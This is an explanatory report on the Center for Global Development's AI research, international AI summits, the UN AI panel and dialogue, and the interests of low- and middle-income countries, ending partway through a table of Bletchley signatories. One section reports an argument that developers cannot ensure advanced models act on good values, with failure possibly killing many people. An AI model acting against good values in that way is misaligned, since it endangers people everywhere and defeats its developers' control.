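# The Center for Global Development on global AI governance and the role of low- and middle-income countries

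## What is the Center for Global Development, and which international AI forums does its work concern?

The Center for Global Development (CGD) is a policy research institute with offices in Washington, DC and London. It opened in 2001, and its researchers study how the decisions of rich-country governments, international institutions and large companies affect people in poorer countries. CGD has long worked on aid, global health, education, migration, climate finance and development finance, and it recently added AI. Its *Mission and Impact* describes CGD's purpose as reducing poverty through economic research that changes what powerful decision makers do.

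CGD has no official position on AI or any other subject. Its posts carry a notice that they reflect their authors' views and that the organisation "does not take institutional positions". "CGD argues" is therefore nearly always inaccurate, because the arguments belong to individual researchers, whose colleagues are free to disagree.

Foundations and governments supply most of the Center for Global Development's (CGD's) money. CGD's *Our Funding* lists four donors that gave a million dollars or more in 2024: Founders Pledge, the Gates Foundation, the Lakeshore Foundation and the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation. The next band included Bloomberg Philanthropies, the European Union, Sweden's aid agency and Open Philanthropy, which also funds a good deal of AI safety research. No AI company appears by name, though four entries are anonymous. CGD says it refuses money from anyone who tries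 to restrict its findings. At least one grant is specifically for AI work. The Gates Foundation's *Center for Global Development* (2025) records $803,714 over 19 months, from August 2025, for tools that help assess whether AI products in poorer countries are fair and effective.

### From scattered posts to an AI initiative

The Center for Global Development's (CGD) current AI programme grew out of a few blog posts. Its *Technology and Development* listing shows two from early 2024 by Han Sheng Chia, one in January on using AI in development and humanitarian programmes and one in April on making AI valuable for the world's poorest. Chia had come from the US Agency for International Development and, before that, GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households. There he helped build an AI-based method of finding and paying recipients during the Covid-19 pandemic. CGD's later AI work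 reflects his background in delivering programmes.

By 30 October 2025, the date of The CGD Podcast's *Where AI Meets Development with Temina Madon and Han Sheng Chia* (2025), the host could introduce Chia as director of "our new AI initiative". The full name is the AI for Global Development Initiative. A job advertisement from autumn 2026, the Center for Global Development's *Policy Fellow*, sets out its three aims:

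- **Effectiveness:** telling AI products that work from those that are hype, with methods that funders and governments can use when they evaluate, buy or expand them.
- **Access:** getting AI to people who lack a connection, a device or a model that handles their language.
- **Transformation:** preparing poorer countries for a world in which AI can do most economically valuable digital work.

International governance fits most naturally under the third aim, though the advertisement describes that aim only in terms of policies, infrastructure and institutions in general. Applicants are, however, asked to know the main international forums on AI. The Center for Global Development's page for the initiative, *AI for Global Development*, lists as recent work a study of how the poorest use AI, a roadmap for AI in more of the world's languages and a playbook for evaluating generative AI.

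CGD's publications of late 2026 also mostly concern subjects other than international forums. Chia and Ohlenburg (2026), in *Helping LMICs Buy, Build, and Stimulate Quality AI Products and Services*, note that governments in poorer countries spend roughly $5.4 trillion a year on procurement, and promise tools to help them buy better AI. McDonnell (2026), in *Learning at the Speed of AI*, proposes testing medical AI through platform trials, which are standing clinical trials that can add new products as they appear. Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, warns indebted governments against costly AI industrial policy and recommends that they make it easier for businesses to adopt the technology. So only a minority of CGD's AI writing concerns the forums described below.

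### The accelerator with OpenAI and the Agency Fund

CGD also works with one of the companies whose products those forums discuss. In September 2024, CGD and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, hosted an event during the UN General Assembly where nonprofits demonstrated AI tools and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke. Chia and Alex Nawar, an OpenAI employee, wrote up the results in the Center for Global Development's *Takeaways from a CGD-OpenAI Event at UNGA*.

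An accelerator followed, giving selected organisations money and technical help for a fixed period. The Agency Fund, which supports nonprofits, leads it in collaboration with CGD and OpenAI. Chia sat on the committee that chose the first group. It had seven members, according to the Center for Global Development's *A New Accelerator to Design and Study AI Applications in Global Development*, though the Agency Fund's chief executive, Temina Madon, later spoke of eight. They include Digital Green, which advises farmers in Nigeria, and Jacaranda Health, which answers questions from expectant mothers in Kenya. Each was to receive at least $500,000, credits for OpenAI's models, and access to engineers and behavioural scientists. The Agency Fund's *AI for Global Development* dates the kickoff in Bangalore to March 2025 and the closing demonstration day to January 2026.

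What does this imply for CGD's independence on AI policy? Less than a suspicious reader might think, but not nothing. OpenAI's credits went to the nonprofits, and OpenAI is absent from CGD's named donors for 2024. Nor did the partnership keep awkward ideas off CGD's own podcast. There, in conversation with Goldstein, a CGD vice president, Madon proposed that AI companies with more than $100 million in investment pay a tax each time outside software calls on their models, to fund products for the rest of the world. (The proposal was hers and not CGD's. Chia answered with the idea of usage credits.)

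However, CGD helps choose and study projects that run on OpenAI's models, and it has an interest in that relationship going well. A CGD page acknowledging donors for 2023 also names the former US Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers as chair of its board. Summers joined OpenAI's board in November 2023 and left two years later, so for a time he served on both. CGD's current list of directors does not include him. These ties are a reason to examine CGD's arguments themselves rather than rely on its reputation for neutrality, though they are not evidence that anyone there softened a conclusion about AI companies.

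### LMICs and the Global South

CGD's researchers usually write about low- and middle-income countries (LMICs), a category the World Bank defines by national income per person. The Bank revises the cut-offs every July. From July 2025 to June 2026, countries with $13,935 or less per person counted as LMICs, and those above that level counted as high-income.

"Global South" is a political term with no official list of countries. The closest to one is the membership of the Group of 77, a bloc of 134 developing countries that negotiates together at the UN.

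Most countries are both low- or middle-income (LMICs) and part of the Global South, so writers often use the terms interchangeably, but the exceptions matter for AI. The United Arab Emirates is rich but belongs to the Group of 77. Ukraine and Moldova are middle-income but are rarely counted as part of the Global South. China was an upper-middle-income country on the 2025–26 list, and so an LMIC, yet it builds frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). An argument about countries that cannot afford computing power therefore does not apply to the Gulf, and an argument about the Global South's political voice may leave out poor countries in Europe.

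### The AI summits

Governments discuss international AI governance in many forums, but two recur in this literature: a series of summits that began in Britain in 2023 and a process inside the United Nations.

The summits have no founding treaty or permanent secretariat. Each host chooses the theme, decides whom to invite and guides the drafting of a closing text, which governments can choose whether to sign. The theme has therefore changed over time, from Britain's "AI Safety Summit" to France's "AI Action Summit" and India's "AI Impact Summit". Companies also attend, and 16 of them made voluntary safety commitments at Seoul.

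| Summit | Date | Host | Signatories of the closing text | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | 28 countries and the EU | Non-binding |
| Seoul | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | Leaders' declaration: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers' statement: 27 countries and the EU | Non-binding |
| Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | About 60, including the EU and the African Union Commission | Non-binding |
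| New Delhi | 18–19 February 2026, within a longer week of events | India | 88 countries and organisations at the close, 91 by 24 February | Non-binding |
| Geneva | 21–22 June 2027 (planned) | Switzerland, with the United Arab Emirates as co-chair | – | – |
| United Arab Emirates | 2028 (planned) | United Arab Emirates | – | – |

The first 88 endorsers of the New Delhi Declaration were 86 countries and two international organisations, according to India's IT minister in Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Press reports often count all the endorsers as countries. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined later, according to the ministry's statement in IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The United States and China endorsed the text, which Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*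 (2026) describes as nonbinding.

Switzerland will host the next AI summit in Geneva in 2027. The United Arab Emirates announced during the New Delhi meeting that it would co-chair that summit and host the following one in 2028, as Sharjah 24's *UAE to host 2028 Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2026) reported. In July 2026, a Swiss minister announced the Geneva dates and named the participation of developing countries as one of the questions Switzerland wants to press, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). In August, the Swiss government chose the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust", set a budget of nearly six million francs and put Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of carrying out the summit's aims, according to La Télé's *Sommet sur l’IA 2027 à Genève* (2026).

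### The United Nations bodies

All 193 UN member states have a seat in the General Assembly, so participation doesn't depend on a host's invitation. Those states negotiated the texts that created the UN's current AI bodies.

The process began in October 2023, when UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed a High-level Advisory Body on AI. Its 39 members came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and served in a personal capacity. James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, and Carme Artigas, a Spanish digital-policy official, led it together. The body could only make recommendations. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out in September 2024. The proposals included an international scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a global fund to help countries that lack computing power and skills.

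Within days, on 22 September 2024, member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology annexed to the broader Pact for the Future. Its most concrete promise on AI was to create two new bodies, the panel and the dialogue. The Compact is a set of promises between governments without the force of a treaty, and no court or agency can punish a state that ignores it.

On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) without a vote. The resolution set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. A negotiating draft dated 17 July, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), limited both to non-military AI.

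The Scientific Panel has forty experts. According to the Global Solutions Initiative's *How to make the UN’s AI Modalities Resolution count*, they serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, disclose conflicts of interest and elect their own co-chairs, and the appointments balance gender and geography. The Panel first met in New York, on 3 March 2026 according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel peace laureate. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a separate scientific assessment that grew out of the Bletchley summit.

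The Panel assesses evidence and tells governments what researchers know about AI's opportunities, risks and effects. It must present its findings at every Dialogue, but it cannot write rules, inspect laboratories or make companies hand over data. Its preliminary report appeared on 1 July 2026 and covers seven domains, from the science of AI and its economic implications to human rights and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The Panel highlighted the risk that policymakers who wait for firm evidence before regulating AI may act too late. Since July, it has begun to publish shorter briefs on single themes.

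The Global Dialogue is a meeting, not a standing committee. Governments take part alongside companies, academics and civil society groups, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), published on the eve of the first session. The session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries. It produced no agreement for governments to sign. In September, the co-chairs issued a summary acknowledging continuing disagreement about what AI governance should cover, what should come first and which institutions it needs.

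The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with the UN ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis as co-chairs. Both countries are high-income by the World Bank's measure, although Saint Kitts and Nevis belongs to the Group of 77. This Dialogue has a harder task than the first because the co-chairs must also hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about the priority areas for international AI governance. Joris de Mooij describes their mandate in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). As of December 2026, governments have not agreed on any common understandings. Whatever they agree on will go to a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027, three months after the summit in Geneva.

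## How do the interests of low- and middle-income countries differ, in CGD's analysis?

CGD's authors seldom discuss directly what governments want from the AI summits or the UN Dialogue, but their economic writing implies an answer. The countries that build frontier AI argue about how to control it and who will lead. Most LMICs are more immediately worried that AI may make other countries richer while removing some of the jobs LMICs were counting on to catch up.

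Philip Schellekens and David Skilling make the fullest version of this argument in *Three Reasons Why AI May Widen Global Inequality*, which the Center for Global Development published in October 2024. They wrote it as part of a UN Development Programme initiative rather than CGD's own AI programme. They note that poorer countries have been catching up with richer ones since 2000, but think AI could slow or reverse this in three ways.

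### How AI could widen the gap

Rich countries are better equipped to gain from AI because they already have the internet connections, data and investors it depends on. Private investors put $67.2 billion into AI in the United States in 2023, 8.7 times as much as in China, which came second. Only 27% of people in low-income countries had internet access, against 93% in high-income ones. A fixed broadband line cost 31% of average monthly income in low-income countries and 1% in high-income countries. Companies in rich countries can use these advantages to extend their lead in finance, pharmaceuticals and advanced manufacturing, which makes those markets harder for newcomers to enter. They can also automate production at home and buy less from countries with cheap labour.

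Poorer countries are also less prepared for disruption. Schellekens and Skilling concede that rich countries may lose more jobs, since more of their people do the skilled office work that AI can take over. But a country like Germany can support and retrain people who lose their jobs. A smaller shock could do more lasting damage in countries where most work is informal and the government has little money to spare.

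The last mechanism is that automation is weakening the standard route to growth for poor countries, which for decades was to move workers off farms and into factories that made goods for export. Schellekens and Skilling cite estimates that Bangladesh's garment industry could lose up to 60% of its jobs by 2030. The usual alternative is to export services, as India and the Philippines do with call centres and IT support, but AI can do much of that work too, so this route may also be disappearing.

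The evidence for these mechanisms is uneven. The broadband and investment figures show that poor countries start behind, but not that AI will push them further back. The garment estimate is an upper bound and covers automation in general, not just AI. Still, the argument about growth models is the most important of the three for understanding what LMICs want, because better access to AI doesn't prevent a country from losing industries such as call centres.

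### Why the gap might narrow instead

Other CGD authors have been less pessimistic. The CGD paper *A New Industrial Revolution*, which uses data up to 2022, measures how exposed each country is to AI. It takes existing scores for how much AI could affect each industry and weights them by that industry's share of the country's exports. Richer countries were generally more exposed, but there was plenty of variation. For example, China was much more exposed than Kazakhstan, which had roughly the same income per person.

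Exposure can mean lost jobs or higher productivity, so the authors describe two possible futures. In one, AI raises growth where exposure is high, and firms in poor countries can't borrow enough to buy the equipment they need to share in that growth. In the other, anyone with a cheap computer and an internet connection can use powerful tools. AI tutors could train engineers for industries like semiconductors, and live translation could let workers sell services abroad. The authors don't say which future is more likely. In their write-up of the CGD-OpenAI event, Chia and Nawar also listed AI's effect on the gap between rich and poor countries as an open question.

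The exposure measure leaves out services, which is a serious weakness. The authors say that including them wouldn't change the overall conclusion. That may be right for the link between income and exposure, but Schellekens and Skilling expect some of the worst damage in call centres and back-office work.

### The Kenyan trial

The hopeful scenario depends on cheap AI helping people who are currently behind. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in Kenya that tested one version of this idea. The researchers recruited 640 small-business owners, mostly young, through Facebook advertisements. They gave a randomly chosen group a WhatsApp business adviser that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and gave the others a standard business guide. They instructed the adviser to tailor its advice to small Kenyan firms, so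 that it would suggest asking family, rather than venture capitalists, for money. Four surveys over the next two months tracked revenue and profit, and 97% of participants completed all of them.

On average, the adviser made no detectable difference. But in a comparison the researchers had planned in advance, businesses that had been doing better than the median before the trial did about 15% better with the adviser, while those that had been doing worse than the median did nearly 10% worse.

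These two figures are not equally solid. The researchers measured results in standard deviations, a unit based on how much businesses vary. The loss for weaker businesses was 0.09 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.15, so it is unlikely to be chance. The gain for stronger businesses was 0.19, but its interval ran from slightly below zero to 0.38, and the researchers themselves called the evidence weak. When the Center for Global Development announced its accelerator, it cited both numbers without mentioning this. (The Agency Fund, which leads the accelerator, also helped pay for the trial.)

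The researchers changed their explanation for why the weaker businesses lost out. In the 2024 draft, they thought struggling owners had asked for help with harder problems. The journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, rejects that explanation and attributes the difference to which advice owners chose to follow, since neither the questions nor the advice appears to account for it. In *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2026) say weaker performers acted on generic or misleading suggestions because they lacked the judgment to filter them out. This matters for product design. A better model might solve the problem if hard questions were the cause, but if the cause is judgment, users may also need training or a human adviser. A model that gave less bad advice would still leave them less to filter.

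The trial is evidence about inequality among Kenyan businesses, and much weaker evidence about inequality between Kenya and the United States. The median participant was 26 and had a college degree, so "weaker" doesn't mean poor by national standards. GPT-4 is also several generations old. The result is unusual too, since *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) notes that among people in similar jobs, AI often helps weaker performers most. The pattern may have reversed because running a business is a less well-defined task. A lot also depends on the product and what people use it for. CGD's accelerator announcement cites a Nigerian trial of AI tutoring that reported nearly two years' worth of typical learning in six weeks.

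### What is known about the poorest users

The people CGD most wants to reach are poorer than business owners with degrees and WhatsApp. In CGD's *(How) Do the Poorest Use AI?*, Daniel Björkegren, an economist at Columbia University, mainly argues that national averages hide this group. For example, Claude users are more likely to be programming in countries where few people use AI. Björkegren thinks this is because the early users are wealthy and not typical residents.

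He therefore asks Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft to break down their usage data by the price of people's phones, the language they write in and whether they live in a city. He expects poor users to ask more often for help with homework and less often with writing, and to do almost no software development. There is little direct evidence for these predictions. His team found that a group of teachers in Sierra Leone used a custom chatbot more often than web search, mainly to look up facts. Another study he cites found that health was one of the most common subjects for gig workers using ChatGPT in India and Brazil. Neither group is likely to include many of the very poorest people. Even the trend between countries is unclear, since the gap in use between them seemed to shrink in OpenAI's data for 2024–25 but widened in more recent data from Microsoft.

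One barrier to using AI is the price of text messages. About 1.7 billion mobile phones have no active internet service, according to the Center for Global Development's *SMS Charges May Be Inhibiting the Use of AI for 1 Billion*, and roughly a billion people depend on them. These people could reach a chatbot by text message if texting were cheap enough. Phone companies and national regulators could presumably solve much of this problem without waiting for an international agreement.

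### Adopting AI or building an industry

If most of the benefit comes from using AI, governments have less reason to spend heavily on producing it. For this reason, Grigorian warned indebted governments about AI industrial policy in November 2026, adding that they often measure its full budgetary cost badly. As his title makes clear, he doesn't think they can stay out of the AI race either.

Others have reached similar conclusions. Sirimanne and Tesfachew, in *How developing countries can make the most of AI*, point out that wages and debt service take up to 80% of public spending in many developing economies. They recommend using existing frontier models. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* warns about tax breaks for data centres and cloud companies, including one that runs until 2047. If countries compete to offer the most generous terms, the World Bank says, the public could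 end up with much of the risk while companies keep much of the return.

Even cheap electricity gives a country only a small advantage in hosting data centres and selling computing power abroad. Using a trade model covering 85 countries, Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, found that production costs differ by only 12–20% between countries, because hardware makes up most of the cost of computing and sells at world prices. Expensive finance, unstable rules or a lack of trust among foreign buyers can easily cancel out that advantage.

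Proenca (2026), however, offers a reasonable objection to stopping at adoption. In *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI*, Proenca considers a future in which robots drive most growth, without predicting it. In that future, countries probably could no longer get rich by exporting the products of cheap labour, and the gains would go to whoever owns the machines. Proenca wants poor countries to do everything they can to help their firms acquire AI-enhanced machines. This is compatible with Grigorian's advice not to subsidise an AI industry, but it is far more ambitious than helping shops and clinics use chatbots. Proenca also takes the problem of disappearing growth models more seriously.

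### Buying AI that works

Governments also buy AI, and CGD's most practical work is about helping them choose what to buy. Chia and Ohlenburg noted in August 2026 that LMIC governments spend $5.4 trillion a year on procurement, an average of 13% of GDP. AI is still a small part of that total, which covers everything from roads to medicines. The World Bank found 2,830 contracts for back-office AI in a sample from 110 LMICs, compared with 11,156 from 40 high-income countries.

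Chia and Ohlenburg distinguish three situations that call for different methods:

- **Buying a finished product.** The government can ask for evidence of how well it performs, and perhaps for an evaluation of its effects on people.
- **Hiring a company to build one.** There is nothing to test yet, so officials have to judge whether the company is capable of delivering, even if it has little relevant experience.
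- **Stimulating a market where no suppliers exist.** Governments can offer prizes or promise to pay for results, and can compare competing systems on the same real-world task.

Chia and Ohlenburg also point out that ordinary procurement copes poorly with how quickly AI improves. A government could be stuck with an outdated system until its next contract, yet even the supplier can't predict what an upgrade will look like. One idea is to tie contracts to benchmarks so that governments can switch when something better appears, but Chia and Ohlenburg aren't sure that benchmarks are stable enough. Their post is a plan for a year of research, so it contains more questions than tested rules.

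The World Bank describes an AI tool in Nigeria that recommended too many laboratory tests because it had learned the medical practices of rich countries. In Bangladesh, a system that used phone data to find poor households for cash transfers was less accurate than traditional methods. A health or welfare ministry may benefit more from being able to catch such failures before signing a contract than from a general declaration on trustworthy AI.

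### The World Bank's more hopeful view

The World Bank's report is the most substantial challenge to CGD's more pessimistic authors. Indermit Gill, the Bank's chief economist, writes in its foreword that developing economies generally have more to gain and less to fear from AI than rich ones. The report estimates that generative AI could automate 4.5% of jobs in LMICs, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries. Gill's foreword puts the high-income share at more than a third, so the rough ratio is probably more reliable than the exact levels. AI could assist workers in a further 16.2% of LMIC jobs. The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) gives a similar share, 18.7%, for high-income countries.

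The Bank also gives encouraging examples, such as a maths tutor in Ghana that works by text message and produced nearly a year of learning for about $5 per student. But its account of the Kenyan trial is more favourable than the original, because it says that only businesses already doing well benefited and leaves out the losses among the others.

The Bank's growth forecasts partly support Schellekens and Skilling. In its most optimistic scenario, AI raises potential annual growth during the 2020s from 1.2% to 3.6% in advanced economies and from 4.1% to 4.9% in developing ones. Both groups grow faster, but the developing countries' growth advantage falls from 2.9 percentage points to 1.3, so they catch up much more slowly. The Bank compares poor countries with how they would have fared without AI, while Schellekens and Skilling compare them with rich countries. Both comparisons are legitimate,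 and a government could welcome AI for raising its own country's growth while objecting to how the gains are divided between countries.

The Bank attributes about two-thirds of the difference in productivity gains to wider adoption in advanced economies, which supports CGD's emphasis on access well. The evidence on outsourcing is less settled. One large freelance platform reported that jobs sent to developing countries fell 39% in 2025, but some studies suggest that AI could increase outsourcing and others find no measurable effect.

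### A stake in catastrophic risks

Gill goes further and tells developing countries to "leave it to the rich world to agonize" over whether AI will doom humanity. This is understandable as advice about where an overstretched ministry should put its staff, but it is wrong about what LMICs have at stake. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* argues that developers have no foolproof way to ensure that the most advanced models act on good values, and that failure could kill many people or even cause human extinction. People in countries with no AI laboratory would die too. The paper concludes that a general concern about AI isn't enough, and that those who care about the Global South should try to influence how companies develop these systems.

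Smaller disasters could hit poorer countries harder. The World Bank warns that old government computer systems and a limited ability to detect incidents leave these countries open to AI-assisted cyberattacks. Neither Schellekens and Skilling nor *A New Industrial Revolution* considers such risks, which leaves a significant gap in their account of what LMICs should want.

Including these risks would also reveal a difficult trade-off for LMICs over open models, which anyone can download and modify. The World Bank advises developing countries to adapt these models to local languages and needs. Strict limits on releasing powerful open models might make a catastrophe less likely, but they could also remove one of the cheapest ways for poorer countries to build AI that suits them.

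### India, Kenya and a small island state

LMICs probably do not share one set of interests. India exports IT services, so it stands to lose outsourcing work, but it also has companies such as Sarvam AI that train their own models, so it can hope to sell AI to others. Kenya has workers who label data for frontier models, so pay and conditions in the AI supply chain are a direct concern there. Some of these workers earned between $1.32 and $2.00 an hour in 2023, when the minimum wage was about $1.20. A small island state that lives on tourism would have little outsourcing work to lose and no realistic prospect of training a frontier model. It would probably care most about the price and reliability of the services it buys from abroad, and about whether foreign companies support its language.

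Some developing countries already profit from the AI boom. According to the World Bank, they supply about half of the world's exports of products used to build AI systems, and the largest exporters among them are China, Mexico, Malaysia, Viet Nam and Thailand. These countries gain when American companies spend more on data centres, but a country that imports both its hardware and its software lacks this export income.

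Governments of countries with similar incomes also differ in how well they can respond. Rwanda is the only one of 25 low-income countries with a published national AI strategy. The World Bank's *AI readiness is a policy choice* identifies 24 countries that are better prepared for AI than expected, and Rwanda is the only low-income country among them. LMICs could probably agree to ask for cheaper access and models that work in more languages. They would find it harder to agree on limits on open models or the movement of chips, because some of them hope to build and sell the technology that others only want to buy.

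## What has CGD said about the summits and the UN, and does the case for inclusion hold?

CGD's researchers have said very little about the forums where LMICs might press these interests. The only documented contribution is a talk Chia gave in Washington shortly before the New Delhi summit. CGD does not appear to have published anything devoted to a summit or a UN AI body, and its AI initiative page lists no such work.

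### CGD's record, forum by forum

CGD does not appear to have commented on the Bletchley summit of November 2023. Its closest statements came in the following months, when it published Chia's first AI posts and a piece by his colleague Charles Kenny on international rules for data, though not for AI models. Kenny argued in March 2024 that countries can have local safeguards for their data even when companies store it abroad. A CGD event the week before had called data localisation, the requirement to store data at home, a "tax" on the poor.

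CGD seems to have published nothing on the Seoul summit either. Chia's post on making AI valuable for the world's poorest appeared three weeks before the summit.

CGD and OpenAI held their September 2024 event the day after governments adopted the Global Digital Compact. In their CGD write-up, Chia and Nawar quoted Guterres's hope that AI could bring a "quantum leap" towards the Sustainable Development Goals. They did not mention the Compact or the High-level Advisory Body, which had published its final report days earlier. The Togolese minister Cina Lawson, a guest, came closest to making a governance demand when she called for investment in electricity, internet access and data centres alongside individual AI projects.

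Paris also seems to have passed without comment. The closest statement came eight months later, when Chia told Goldstein on CGD's podcast that safety is "table stakes". He meant that an AI product must not encourage self-harm or give wrong answers in a medical emergency, but that a perfectly safe tutor can still fail to teach. (He added that safety isn't easy to achieve.)

CGD has a firmer link to the New Delhi summit. In early February 2026, the Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank, and The Dialogue, an Indian one, held an official pre-summit event in Washington, sponsored by Google. Omaar and Kertai (2026), in *Pre-Summit Event for 2026 AI Impact Summit*, report that Chia spoke about Indian nonprofits that use AI to help farmers and pregnant women. He said that powerful models aren't enough where people lack good connectivity or a way to use AI by voice or text message. Chia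 spoke on the panel about adoption, not the one about governance, whose speakers came from Google, Amazon Web Services, the Indian conglomerate Mahindra and a US-India business forum.

### Why LMICs should have a seat

The argument from legitimacy is that countries have less reason to respect rules that others wrote for them. In support, Artigas and Manyika (2024), who led the UN's High-level Advisory Body, report that in a sample of major AI governance efforts outside the UN, seven countries had joined every one, while 118, mostly in the Global South, had joined none. The 118 is the better evidence, because the sample included a statement by the G7, which has only seven member countries. Adan, Trager and colleagues (2024), in *Voice and Access in AI*, likewise find that a few countries dominate both AI development and AI governance.

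No CGD author seems to have made this argument about AI. Pisa, Dixon and Nwankwo (2021) came closest in *Why Data Protection Matters for Development*, which called for more inclusion and stronger regulators in data governance after a project that consulted more than 100 experts. A later CGD post, *Reimagining Tech for Good*, offers a reason to doubt that including a government always gives its people a voice. The post, apparently by Chia, who mentions having led humanitarian work at GiveDirectly, warns that many states have strong incentives to manipulate AI for political ends while claiming to act in the public interest.

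The second, practical argument is that AI rules may fail if only a few countries apply them. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI makes this argument in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), pointing out that companies build AI with materials and data from many countries and that their products reach nearly every country. If a few rich countries restricted a dangerous kind of model, a developer could train it in a data centre elsewhere. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, argue that countries such as India and Singapore could therefore have real influence over rules meant to prevent an AI catastrophe. This is a good reason to include countries with data centres, chip factories or large markets, but a much weaker reason to include countries without them, such as Malawi.

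CGD's comparable work is again about data. *How Can Multilaterals Strengthen Global Data Governance*, by Pisa and Nwankwo, summarises a roundtable on the patchwork of rules for sending data across borders. This patchwork may make it harder for LMICs to join the digital economy and develop their own rules. Another CGD roundtable brief, *Do Evolving Digital Trade Rules Create an Uneven Playing Field?*, adds that harmonising national rules is always political. Both briefs record the views of participants, not CGD staff.

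CGD's publications make the argument from local knowledge much more readily. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) applies it to governance, arguing that supposedly universal principles such as "trustworthy" AI carry assumptions from rich countries and can miss harms elsewhere. CGD's *A Roadmap for AI That Speaks the World's Languages* applies it to products. Swahili in inland Congo differs from Swahili on the Kenyan coast, and a Rwandan mother may switch to French words when she talks about health, so only local people can judge whether a system understands them. At CGD's October 2025 event *Evaluating AI*, Mohammed Husain of OpenAI said that GPT-5 could give medical recommendations that made no sense in some countries.

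Outsiders can also misjudge what people in poorer countries think of AI. The Carnegie Endowment cites a 2021 poll in which distrust was highest in lower-income countries, but Björkegren's post for the Center for Global Development cites Anthropic interviews in which people in LMICs were much more optimistic than others.

The CGD roadmap proposes a market that pays communities for language data and gets other speakers to check it. *Reimagining Tech for Good* similarly proposes that nonprofits and governments share what they know with technology companies. Neither proposal requires LMICs to attend a summit. A diplomat from Kinshasa may know no more than one from Paris about how well a chatbot works for an elderly farmer on a bad phone line. Diplomats can say whether their regulators could enforce a proposed rule, but local knowledge is mainly a reason to involve LMICs in testing AI.

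The last argument, on which most of CGD's AI programme is based, is that LMICs should get a fair share of the benefits. CGD's *My AI Priors* explains why the market probably won't provide this by itself. Computing power and data are scarce, so companies will serve profitable uses first and are unlikely to make the world's 500 million smallholder farmers a priority. *What the India AI summit taught us* (Latif, 2026) reports that Guterres called in New Delhi for a $3 billion fund to help developing countries build AI capacity. Private donors could provide far more. In CGD's *We Can Spend $50 Billion a Year Effectively*, CGD president Rachel Glennerster and a co-author put possible philanthropic spending from the AI boom at $37 billion to $100 billion a year.

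That money could help poor people without any LMIC government taking part in AI governance. In *The Differentiated Global South*, Cai and Guan even argue that inclusion depends on "capability provision", meaning the ability to evaluate models, regulate purchases and obtain computing power, rather than on formal representation. But donors who provide the capability also decide what it is for, and recipients without representation have little say in that decision.

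### Would a small group do better?

A few countries build nearly all of the most advanced AI. Tech Policy Press' *The dangers of imposing Global North approaches to AI governance* cites a count of 109 important machine-learning models, 101 of which came from the United States, Western Europe or China. An agreement among a handful of governments could therefore cover most frontier development, and they can agree faster than the UN's 193 members. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes, which test advanced models, around the time of the Bletchley summit. The UN took eleven months after the Compact to set up its Panel and Dialogue, and the Panel first met six months after that.

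In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) make the related argument that only networked and distributed governance can keep up with AI. But they also recommend giving LMICs better access to the bodies that set technical standards.

The main problem with the case for a small group is that LMICs haven't been the chief obstacle to agreement. The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration in February 2025. *The AI Race* (2025), from the South Centre, an intergovernmental research body of developing countries, describes the competing approaches to AI governance as "an ocean apart". Excluding Kenya would not have settled that disagreement. Small groups haven't produced stronger rules either. The ten countries that signed the leaders' declaration at Seoul were all high-income, and their text was no more binding than the other summit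 texts. A small technical group can also include an LMIC without becoming unwieldy. Kenya, for example, was a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes, which first met in November 2024.

In an emergency, however, a small group is probably better. If tests showed that a new model could help someone build a biological weapon, governments with power over its developer might have to act within days, and a Dialogue that meets once a year would be too slow. A small group might also draft global rules a few months faster, but that would help little if most governments then ignored them.

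### Who signed at Bletchley

The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called it "a major diplomatic achievement" that Britain persuaded China, Brazil, India and Indonesia to sign up at Bletchley. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* was more critical. The table sorts the 28 countries that signed, excluding the EU, by their World Bank income group at the time.

| Income group | Signatories | Number |
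|---|---|---|
| High | Australia, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, United Arab Emirates, United Kingdom, United States | 18 |
| Upper-middle | Brazil, China, Indonesia, Türkiye | 4 |
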